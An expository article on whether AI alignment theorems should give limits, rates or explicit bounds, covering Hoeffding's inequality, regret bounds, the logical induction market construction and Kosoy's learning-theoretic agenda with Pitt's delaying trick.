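# Asymptotic guarantees and finite bounds in AI alignment theorems

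## Limits, rates and explicit numbers in theorems

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of this work is experimental, but some of it is mathematical. Researchers describe an agent and its surroundings mathematically, define a property that counts as safe or competent behaviour, and prove that the agent has it. Many of the resulting theorems are about what eventually happens, for example that the agent's predictions become accurate or its mistakes become rare, given enough time, data or computing power. A limit theorem, or asymptotic guarantee, establishes that a property eventually holds without giving the time or resources needed.

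Suppose a builder gives an AI design to a prover, an AI system that searches for proofs, and gets back a computer-checked proof that the design is safe "in the limit". The builder now knows that, if the theorem's assumptions hold, the design will be safe after some moment. This rules out a design that stays unsafe however long it runs. But the proof would be valid whether that moment came a second after launch or a billion years after it, and the builder learns nothing about what the system does before then. Alignment theorists disagree about how much more a theorem should establish.

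### Four guarantees about one coin

Someone estimates a coin's bias, the chance p that it lands heads, by tossing it n times and taking the fraction of heads. How good is the estimate?

The least informative answer is the law of large numbers, a limit theorem by which the fraction of heads converges to p as n grows. It holds for every coin but does not specify how many tosses are enough for any of them. An estimator can also converge and still be very inaccurate over any finite number of tosses. For example, an estimator that answers "zero" for the first trillion tosses, regardless of the results, and then switches to the fraction of heads also converges to p. Convergence alone therefore gives no reason to prefer using the fraction of heads from the start.

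A rate adds the speed at which the error shrinks. For the coin, the typical error falls in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many tosses halve it. Mathematicians usually write this in big-O notation. An error of O(1/√n) means that there are two fixed numbers, C and n₀, such that the error is at most C/√n for every n above n₀. The notation omits both numbers. This makes methods easier to compare, because constants often depend on incidental details, but the actual size of the error can't be worked out without them. Getting the bound down to 0.01 takes 2,500 tosses if C is 0.5 and ten billion if C is 1,000. Even the perverse estimator has an error of O(1/√n). Setting C to one million covers its first trillion tosses, because C/√n is then at least 1 and no estimate of a probability can be off by more than 1. Big-O notation omits the constants from running times too. A program that takes 10¹⁰⁰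 × n steps is O(n), which is a better rate than n², but it is faster than a program that takes n² steps only when n exceeds 10¹⁰⁰.

An explicit bound writes every constant out. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality which implies that, for independent tosses, the chance of the fraction of heads missing p by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Anyone can put numbers into this. Choose a failure chance δ that seems acceptable, require the expression to be no larger than δ, and solve for n:

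n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 and a failure chance of one in a million, ln(2/δ) is about 14.5 and 2ε² is 0.0002, which gives about 72,500 tosses, or some twenty hours at one toss a second. Reducing the failure chance to one in a billion raises the number of tosses only to about 107,000, while reducing the error to 0.001 instead raises it to more than seven million.

A bound with explicit constants can still be useless. For 1,000 tosses and an error of 0.01, Hoeffding's bound is 1.64, which tells us nothing because a probability is never more than 1. Theorists call a bound vacuous when it is true but adds nothing to what was already obvious. The table compares Hoeffding's bound with the approximate true probability of such an error for a fair coin.

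| Tosses | Hoeffding's bound on the chance of missing by 0.01 | Approximate true chance, fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.64 (vacuous) | 0.53 |
| 3,466 | 1.00 (vacuous) | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.046 |
| 30,000 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 72,544 | 0.000001 | 0.00000007 |

For a fair coin, roughly 60,000 tosses would be enough to reach one in a million, so the formula overestimates the number needed by about a fifth. That excess is modest for a bound that covers every coin. Such a bound, explicit and informative at the sizes people work with, is the most demanding form of guarantee.

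*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sorts ways of verifying an AI system into levels from 0 to 10, and the upper levels follow a similar progression. At Level 6, the check would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At Level 8, a formula gives how much remains uncovered after a finite run, and at Level 9, the verifier produces an upper bound on the true probability of failure. The paper holds that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above, but its definition of a guaranteed safe system also accepts an asymptotic guarantee.

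### The order of the quantifiers

These guarantees differ in the order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". For example, if every lock has a key that opens it, there may still be no single key that opens them all.

By the law of large numbers, for every coin and every ε and δ greater than 0, there is an N such that N or more tosses are enough to estimate the coin's bias to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Because "there is an N" comes after "for every coin", N may depend on the coin's bias, which the person tossing does not know. Hoeffding's inequality implies the stronger statement that for every ε and δ, a single N suffices for every coin. It also gives a formula for N, so someone with an unknown coin can work out how many tosses are enough.

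This reordering is not always possible. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *soft analysis hard analysis and the finite convergence principle* (2007), considers a simple limit theorem, which says that a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that never decreases must settle down. There is no step by which all such sequences have settled to within 0.1, because a sequence can stay at 0 until step M and then jump to 1, and M can be as large as one likes. Tao gives a version with a finite bound, which guarantees a long stretch where the sequence barely changes instead of permanent settling, but he warns that bounds of this sort "can be quite poor".

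If a machine runs forever and makes exactly one catastrophic error, its running count of such errors is a sequence like Tao's. The theorem "the errors eventually stop" is therefore true of the machine, whether the error comes tomorrow or in a thousand years.

Statements about rates also have quantifiers. In the standard theory of learning from examples, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a bound must hold with the same constants for every possible source of data. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, study a weaker requirement, under which the constants may depend on the source. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) applies the same distinction to economics and attributes it to the order of the quantifiers.

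Bousquet and colleagues use the example of a finite set of candidate classifiers, at least one of which makes no errors. Let g be the smallest error rate among the imperfect ones. Any given imperfect classifier labels n examples correctly with probability at most (1−g)ⁿ. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one imperfect classifier fits all the data is therefore at most 1,000 × (1−g)ⁿ. This bound falls exponentially with n, which is generally the fastest rate possible for this kind of learning. But g depends on the source of the data, and the learner does not know it. The rate is exponential in both cases, but about 110 examples bring the chance below 1% if g is 0.1, while it takes about 11.5 million if g is one in a million.

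There is still a case for the weaker requirement. Bousquet and colleagues point out that the PAC bound lets the worst source of data change with the sample size, whereas in practice the source stays fixed as the sample grows, and that in experiments errors have fallen much faster than PAC theory predicts. The PAC bound is also vacuous when the sample size n is small compared with the VC dimension d, a measure of how rich the set of classifiers is. The bound is proportional to d/n and capped at 1, so in that case it allows an error rate of 100%. A theorist may therefore have to choose between a rate that describes real learning well but gives no number in advance and a uniform bound whose number is too pessimistic to use.

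### From coins to agents

An agent's situation is harder than a coin-tosser's, because its choices affect what it observes and what it earns. Its regret is the reward it loses, over some period, compared with the best strategy available to someone who knew the environment. For example, an agent might choose each turn between a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 50% of the time, earning a dollar for each head. Someone who knew the biases would always toss the first coin. Each toss of the second therefore costs ten cents on average, so an agent that tosses it 1,000 times in 10,000 turns has a regret of $100.

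An agent that never improves has regret that grows in proportion to time. Sublinear regret grows more slowly, so the average regret per turn tends to zero. On its own, this result establishes only a limit. A theorem that regret grows like the square root of the number of turns also gives a rate. Under that rate, a run a hundred times longer has ten times the total regret and a tenth of the average regret per turn.

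Such results cover a hypothesis class, the set of possible environments for which the guarantee is proved. In the example, it might be all pairs of coins with fixed biases. A setting is realizable when the true environment belongs to the class, and the guarantee does not apply outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an exposition of this theory, describes an agent that takes the worse action for as long as its observations follow one particular pattern, and plays well once the pattern breaks. Coins with fixed biases very rarely produce such a pattern for long, so the agent's expected regret is tiny across the whole class. But if the environment produces the pattern forever, the agent always takes the worse action. That environment is outside the class, so the regret bound does not apply to it, even with its constants written out.

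Learning by trial and error also requires that the agent be able to recover from its errors. A trap is an irreversible transition after which the agent can no longer do well. The same exposition describes two worlds in which the first action permanently determines the outcome. In one, a certain action leads to Heaven and any other leads to Hell, and in the other the results are reversed. No strategy has low regret in both worlds, so no agent can learn a class that contains both.

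Theorists can make realizability more plausible by enlarging the class of environments, at the extreme to include every environment that a computer program could simulate. Bounds for such classes often involve Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed universal machine (one that can run any program). A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so a bound that contains it may be impossible to evaluate even if it has no hidden constants.

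### The choice of statement

When proofs were scarce, a theorist might reasonably settle for whatever theorem could be proved. AI provers have made the choice of statement more pressing. Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, wrote that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement as well as the proof. The statement has to be checked separately because it can differ from the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about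 Lean, contains a line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also reports that, of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. Experts could compare the Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis with an agreed statement, but alignment has few agreed statements. Whoever writes a formal conjecture, an unproved statement precise enough for a proof checker to accept or reject a proposed proof, has to decide whether a guarantee that holds "eventually" is good enough, and a prover that succeeds will return a proof of exactly what the conjecture states.

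Researchers disagree about whether alignment theorems should give limits, rates or explicit numbers. Those who favour limit theorems want to settle what ideal reasoning or behaviour would be before asking what resources it would need. Their leading example is *Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements and refines them over time. Those who favour rates, among them learning theorists such as Vanessa Kosoy, want to know how fast regret falls and how running time grows, and usually leave the constants unstated. Those who favour explicit numbers want a figure they can compare with the resources available. For example, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks for a bound on proof length that would turn an argument about cooperating programs "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

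## The case for limit theorems: logical induction

People who prove limit theorems before finite bounds often start from a problem that nobody could solve even with unlimited computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the method in the essay *unbounded analysis*, which is to work out what a program would do on a computer larger than any that could physically exist.

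The essay's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas nothing in a chess position determines the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. No computer could finish that search, and another 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Shannon still understood, as Poe had not, what kind of work a chess program has to do. Yudkowsky concludes that people who can't describe a program that solves a problem in principle are confused about the problem itself, and certainly can't solve it with limited resources.

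Work on practical programs can hide this kind of confusion. A programmer might spend months on the chessboard display, using random numbers in place of the "goodness" of each move, before noticing that nobody had defined goodness. Asking for a program that would run on an impossibly large computer exposes the gap sooner. A complete definition also lets critics examine an idea in detail. The essay cites AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeking agent. With AIXI, people could say exactly, for the first time, how such an agent's aims would fail to match human values.

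One drawback of the method is that nobody can run the code, so some errors go unnoticed. The idealization can also remove the difficulty that the theorist wanted to study, which makes the resulting limit theorem less valuable. Suppose the question is how an agent could trust a successor that it builds. If the theorist lets the agent simulate the successor exactly, the agent must be larger than the successor. This excludes the interesting case, in which the successor is at least as capable as the agent that built it.

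### Uncertainty about mathematics

Logical induction is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from "1 + 1 = 2". By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as likely as anything that implies it, so a reasoner who obeys those laws must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it.

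Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed many requirements for reasoning under this kind of uncertainty, and *Logical Induction* collects seventeen of them, some of which conflict. We might want a reasoner's probabilities to be computable and to become logically consistent in the limit. We might also want its probability for a true generalization, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" (if that is true), to approach certainty as it checks more cases. Each requirement sounds modest, but no reasoner can satisfy all three, and nobody would discover this by trying to make a program faster.

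Logical inductors meet twelve of the seventeen requirements. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) points out that the design aims at only two of them: the probabilities must be computable, and no efficient betting strategy may exploit them. The other ten follow from these two. This is probably the best argument for proving the limit first. Before the theorem, it was reasonable to wonder whether any reasoner could have all these properties at once.

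### A market in mathematical sentences

In the definition of a logical inductor, probabilities are prices. A share in a sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers), is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%.

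Meanwhile, a deductive process releases theorems. By day n it has released a finite list, Dₙ, and the list only grows. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The plausible worlds on day n are the assignments of "true" and "false" to sentences that agree with everything in Dₙ and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". As the list grows, it gradually eliminates some of them.

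A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. The program must produce the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy must also be continuous in the prices, so that a tiny change in price can't cause a jump from buying to selling.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound across every day and every world that is plausible on that day. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has never risked more than 50 cents times t, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without limit.

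A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose neither φ nor ψ is provable but "φ or ψ" is. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 altogether. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in total in every plausible world.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of daily prices that no efficient trader exploits. This condition weakens an older one, which requires avoiding every Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it). A classic argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book. But avoiding every Dutch book requires knowing every logical fact that a bookmaker might know. The logical induction criterion requires protection only against strategies that an efficient program could find, and only against unlimited losses.

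### Building the prices

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because there are infinitely many efficient traders and the prices depend on trades that depend on the prices. *Logical Induction* gives an algorithm that computes such prices using three parts: a budgeter, a trading firm and a market maker.

The budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and scales down the trader's orders whenever they could make the trader lose more than b dollars in some plausible world. It does not change the orders of a trader that would never have reached this limit.

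The trading firm merges all efficient traders into one. A computer can list them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping each program when its time runs out. On day n, the firm uses the first n traders on the list, each in versions with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the traders can together lose at most $2, so if any one of them makes unlimited profits, the firm does too.

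The market maker takes the firm's strategy for the day and looks for prices at which the firm can't make money. Such prices exist by a fixed-point argument. From any set of prices, an adjustment raises the price of each sentence the firm would buy and lowers the price of each it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous because the firm's strategy is, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm finds a close approximation by trying one set of prices after another until it finds one where the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. These gains total at most $1, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

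A sentence about its own price, such as "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today", shows most clearly why traders must be continuous. If a trader bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above, the market maker would have no stable price to set. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do nothing at some price in between.

### What the criterion implies

Proofs about logical inductors tend to work by contradiction. If the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could exploit them, which is impossible by the definition of a logical inductor.

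The proof that prices converge works by contradiction. Suppose the price of a sentence never settles. Then there are a price p and a gap ε such that the sentence costs less than p − ε on infinitely many days and more than p + ε on infinitely many others. A trader can repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price, earning at least 2ε in each of infinitely many rounds. The trader never holds more than one share, so it never risks more than $1. This would be exploitation, so the price must settle. The main extra step in the full proof is replacing the sudden switch between buying and selling with a gradual one.

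Similar arguments establish limit coherence, which means that the final prices obey the laws of probability. The final price is 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one. If two sentences exclude each other, the final price of "one or the other" is the sum of their final prices.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, a property called non-dogmatism. Suppose a trader has $1 and buys one share of such a sentence when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, but if the price sank to zero, it would collect shares without limit. Because nothing ever refutes the sentence, there would always be a plausible world in which each share was worth $1. A further theorem shows that the final price of any sentence the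 axioms do not refute is at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is a version of the sentence's Kolmogorov complexity and C is a positive constant whose value the theorem does not give.

An earlier algorithm by Abram Demski had limit coherence, but logical inductors also learn to outpace deduction. For example, a program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms can't prove this in general. For each particular n, the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, but the run may take an enormous time. The sentences themselves are easy to write down. A theorem called provability induction shows that the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, no matter how quickly the proofs get longer. If it didn't, a trader could keep profiting by buying underpriced sentences and waiting for the proofs. *Logical Induction* compares this to the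 rigorous mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

When outcomes have no pattern that an efficient method could detect, prices approach the frequency of each outcome. For example, if no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents for later and later digits.

The algorithm outpaces deduction when time is counted in days, but a day is not a fixed amount of computing. The algorithm may do far more work on day n than it takes to produce Dₙ. Spending that extra time on a search for proofs would not be enough to match the result, because the theorem holds however fast the proofs grow, including when finding them would take longer than the algorithm's whole computation for the day. The limit theorem is therefore quite demanding, even though it gives no date by which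 the algorithm must succeed.

### When the limit arrives

In the paper's terms, the inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if for every ε there is a day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n is within ε of the right value. N can be arbitrarily large, so a pattern that the inductor takes a trillion years to learn still counts as timely.

*Logical Induction* lists "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds" among its algorithm's drawbacks. The running time isn't well defined until someone chooses an order for listing the traders and for searching through possible prices. There should be a trade-off between the computation per day and the number of days needed, but the paper leaves this as an open problem. Four years later, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) noted that the theory still gave no effective estimates of how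 much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks, and proposed developing such estimates as a way to improve the theory.

One explicit bound can be derived from the existence proof. The trading firm gains at most $1 in total, and the weighted losses of all the other traders total at most $2, so trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, this is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. If a mistake in the prices earns that trader one cent a day, the bound allows the mistake to occur on 7.6 × 10³² days and doesn't require those days to come early.

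A better algorithm might shrink this number, but the paper proves a limit that applies to every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs. The price of each provable sentence φ tends to 1, so for any margin ε > 0 there is a deadline after which the price stays above 1 − ε. No computable function accepts every sentence φ and margin ε and returns a deadline that is correct whenever φ is provable.

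The proof shows that a computable f would make it possible to decide which sentences are provable. Given a sentence φ, run two searches side by side:

- The proof search goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of φ.
- The price search looks for a missed deadline, that is, a whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is provable, the proof search succeeds and the price search never does, because f gives correct deadlines for provable sentences. If φ is not provable, the proof search never succeeds, but by non-dogmatism the price of φ settles below 1. For a large enough b, the price stays below 1 − 1/b from some day on, so the price search finds a missed deadline. Either way the procedure finishes, and we learn whether φ is provable. Now let φ be the sentence "this program eventually halts". If the axioms prove only true statements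 about programs, φ is provable exactly when the program halts, so the procedure would tell us whether any given program halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The argument assumes only that prices are computable and that the prices of unprovable sentences end below 1. Any reasoner with both properties has the same limitation, including one that keeps every price at zero until it finds a proof, so the limitation is not a defect specific to the logical induction algorithm. The result rules out a deadline that can be computed from the sentence alone and works for every provable sentence. There could still be a computable deadline for a restricted class of sentences, or one that also depends on the length of the shortest proof.

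For anyone hoping to apply the theory to a real system, slow convergence may be less troubling than how little the criterion constrains prices in the meantime. *Logical Induction* also proves that a logical inductor remains one if its prices on finitely many days are replaced with any others. The paper gives the example of setting every price to zero on day 23, but the same could be done for the first trillion days. Exploitation means unlimited profit, and a trader can win only a finite amount in a finite number of days. Similarly, the coin estimator can answer "zero" for its first trillion tosses and still converge. The criterion alone therefore gives no bound on how wrong the prices might be on a particular day. Such a bound would have to come from the details of a specific algorithm.

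### From probabilities to decisions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to decisions and gives a stronger result on running time. In each round, the agent picks an option, states an estimate of the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. For example, it might choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, but an agent that can't do so should presumably take the 0.6.

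The criterion compares the agent with a list of hypotheses, programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward. In the limit, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. If a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards in these tests grows without limit.

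An agent can meet the criterion by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth, and the agent follows the highest bidder. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so none is permanently excluded.

If each hypothesis takes O(g(t)) steps in round t, this agent takes O(g(t) × q(t)) steps, where q can grow arbitrarily slowly. This running time is close to the best possible, up to constants, because under mild conditions no agent that meets the criterion can run in O(g(t)) steps. If one did, a hypothesis could simulate it, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

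Oesterheld and colleagues prove only limit results about rewards, without stating a rate. If every decision includes an option that guarantees some reward, and an efficient program can identify the option and the amount, then in the limit the agent's average reward is at least the average of those amounts. They also argue that a theory of how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem "cannot exist".

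Their construction does yield a rate in this simple case, however, and the rate depends on a choice of allowance that doesn't affect the limit theorem. The agent's total overestimation is at most the total allowance paid out. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n, so the average overestimation after 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.012. But with so small an allowance, the tenth hypothesis needs about 1.5 × 10⁴³ rounds before it has enough to bid 1, if it hasn't won an auction by then. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also satisfies the conditions of the proof, and it cuts the wait to about 2,600 rounds. With this allowance, if the tenth hypothesis always keeps its promises, the agent's average reward after a million rounds is at most 0.006 below what the hypothesis promised. But a program 100 bits long, which might be around number 2¹⁰⁰ on the list, would still wait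 for more than 10¹¹⁹ rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues also do not require sublinear regret. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Whichever option a deterministic agent takes, the other would have paid 0.5 more. Its regret therefore grows linearly, even if it always takes the certain 0.5, which is the best it can do. An agent with an independent source of random numbers can achieve sublinear regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require randomizing.

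### The criterion and the algorithm

Defenders answer complaints about the algorithm's speed by pointing out that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use", as *Logical Induction* puts it. The paper compares them instead to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which describes an ideal predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No computer can run that predictor, but its basic idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning, and practical methods of this kind often work well. The paper leaves to experiment the question of whether a cut-down logical inductor, with a modest set of simple traders, would also work well.

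On this view, logical induction's contribution is its criterion, a single condition that implies many desirable properties, much as the ban on Dutch books implies the laws of probability. The criterion can also be adapted. For example, allowing only traders that run in linear time gives a less capable inductor that needs less computation and can be constructed by the same method. In 2026, Levine still offered logical induction as one answer to how an agent should judge what another program will do before the agent has a proof.

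The reply is convincing about the algorithm. An inefficient construction is enough to show that the criterion can be met, and a faster one could replace it without changing any of the theorems. The reply is much less convincing about the arbitrary initial period, because the criterion itself allows it. A fast algorithm could meet the criterion and still produce nonsense for its first trillion days. Ruling this out would take a stronger criterion, which might set a deadline for sentences with proofs of a known length. Because of the halting problem, it can't set a computable deadline for every provable sentence.

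## The case for rates: regret bounds and running time

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, has argued since 2018 that a theory of agents should give regret bounds with stated rates for learners that run in a reasonable time. Her programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, treats alignment as part of a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. It expresses desired behaviour as a reward and looks for algorithms with provably low regret. If the reward reflects what people want, a bound on regret, or lost reward, is to some extent also a bound on misaligned behaviour. Kosoy hopes that such bounds will eventually support numerical estimates of risk, because people may get only one chance to deploy a very powerful system safely.

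The agenda also uses limits, but it takes them differently from logical induction. An agent that runs forever can waste its first trillion days and still do well in the limit. Kosoy instead gives the agent a fixed lifespan, counts everything it loses from the first turn to the last, and asks how the total grows as the lifespan gets longer. She usually leaves out constants, and defends this the way computer scientists defend big-O notation. The analysis starts with how resource use grows, even though people ultimately care about inputs of a particular size.

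### Regret over a fixed period

Suppose an agent acts for T turns, and let V* be the highest average reward per turn available to someone who knew the environment. The agent's regret over the horizon T is

R_T = T × V* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where r₁ is the reward on the first turn, and so on, and E stands for the expected value.

The simplest setting is a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. On each turn the agent picks one of several options, and what happens depends only on the option it picked. Take two coins with unknown biases and a dollar for each head. One simple strategy is to toss each coin m times and then stay with whichever gave more heads. Let Δ be the difference between the biases. The trial period costs mΔ, because only the m tosses of the worse coin lose anything. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of then choosing the wrong coin is at most exp(−mΔ²), and that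 mistake costs at most TΔ. Therefore

R_T ≤ mΔ + TΔ × exp(−mΔ²)

The agent doesn't know Δ, so the bound has to cover every possible value. The first term is never more than m. The second is largest when Δ is 1/√(2m), where it comes to about 0.43 × T/√m. Setting m to about 0.36 × T^(2/3) makes the sum of these two limits as small as possible and gives, apart from rounding,

R_T ≤ 1.08 × T^(2/3)

for every pair of coins.

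We can use this bound to calculate how long the agent needs to reach a given average loss. At one toss a second, a million turns take eleven and a half days. By then the agent has lost at most $10,800 in expectation, or about 1.1 cents a turn. The bound guarantees an average loss of a tenth of a cent after about 1.26 billion turns, or 40 years. Better strategies have regret proportional to √T. If the regret were at most 2√T, the agent would reach a tenth of a cent within 46 days. But a theorem that gives only O(√T) would also be true if the constant were 200, and reaching a tenth of a cent could then take almost 1,300 years.

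A regret bound also limits how often the agent chooses any particular harmful option. If the option pays 50 cents a turn less than the best one, each use adds 50 cents to the regret. A regret of at most $10,800 over a million turns therefore allows at most 21,600 uses on average, and whether that is safe depends on the harm.

Theorists sometimes average regret over the hypothesis class. A prior ζ gives each environment e in the class a probability ζ(e), and the Bayesian regret is

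BR_T = the sum over all e of ζ(e) × R_T(e)

where R_T(e) is the regret in environment e. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the first of two coins lands heads 60% of the time and the second 50%, and gives a 1% chance to the reverse. If it always tosses the first coin for 10,000 turns, its regret is zero in the likely world and $1,000 in the unlikely one. Its Bayesian regret is only $10.

Because regret is never negative, a Bayesian regret of at most B implies a regret of at most B/ζ(e) in each environment e, where ζ(e) is the environment's prior probability. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* includes a theorem that, for a countable class and a prior that gives every environment positive probability, the average Bayesian regret per turn tends to zero exactly when the average regret tends to zero in every environment. Over any fixed period, however,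 Bayesian regret and the regret in a single environment can differ greatly. If an environment has a prior probability of 2^(−100), a Bayesian regret of one dollar is compatible with a regret of about 10³⁰ dollars there.

### The delaying trick

Regret measures lost reward and does not count the computation an agent needs to choose its actions. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that it is too weak to require only sublinear regret from a learner that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Almost any slow learner can meet this requirement by using Pitt's delaying trick.

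A learner might have low regret on a problem that takes n bits to describe, but need 2ⁿ steps of computing on every turn. We can alter it to repeat one arbitrary action for the first 2ⁿ turns and record what happens, which takes hardly any computing, and then run the original calculation. By then more than 2ⁿ turns have passed, so the calculation takes fewer steps than there have been turns, and its running time counts as polynomial in the amount of data. If the learner can lose at most one unit of reward per turn, the delay loses it at most 2ⁿ units. This loss doesn't depend on the total number of turns, T, so the average regret still tends to zero.

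The altered learner therefore has sublinear regret and polynomial running time but is useless. At a million turns a second, it would start learning after 36 years if n were 50, and after about 40 quadrillion years if n were 100. A learner that knows T in advance can be even cruder and not try to learn unless T is more than 2ⁿ.

Research on how machines learn grammars has met similar difficulties. In its standard framework, which dates from 1967, a learner sees examples from a language and must eventually settle on a correct description of it. *Efficiency in the identification in the limit learning paradigm* (2016), a survey by Eyraud, Heinz and Yoshinaka, reports that the original definition included no efficiency bounds and that how best to add them was still an open problem almost fifty years later.

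Kosoy and Pathak's solution is to demand more of the regret. In their definition, a learner is computationally efficient if its running time is polynomial in n and T and its regret satisfies

R_T ≤ p(n) × T^(1−α)

for some polynomial p and some fixed α greater than zero. The same p and α must work for every problem in the family and every horizon.

To see how this blocks the trick, suppose that p(n) is n³, α is ½, and the arbitrary action loses 10 cents a turn. When n is 100, the delay ends at turn 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, by which time the learner has lost about 1.3 × 10²⁹ dollars. The bound allows a loss of 100³ × 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10²¹ dollars, so the learner has exceeded it by a factor of about a hundred million. The delayed learner satisfies the bound when n is 30, but violates it from n = 39 upwards. A larger polynomial or a smaller α only postpones the failure to a larger n, because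 the learner's loss divided by the allowance contains the factor 2^(αn), which eventually outgrows any polynomial.

A weaker rate would not be enough. For example, n × T/log₂T is sublinear in T, but it is at least T for every horizon from 2 up to 2ⁿ. No learner can lose more than T, so every learner meets the bound at those horizons. For longer horizons, the bound is still large enough to cover the loss from the delay. The trick would therefore satisfy it for every n, which is why the definition requires the exponent of T to be less than 1.

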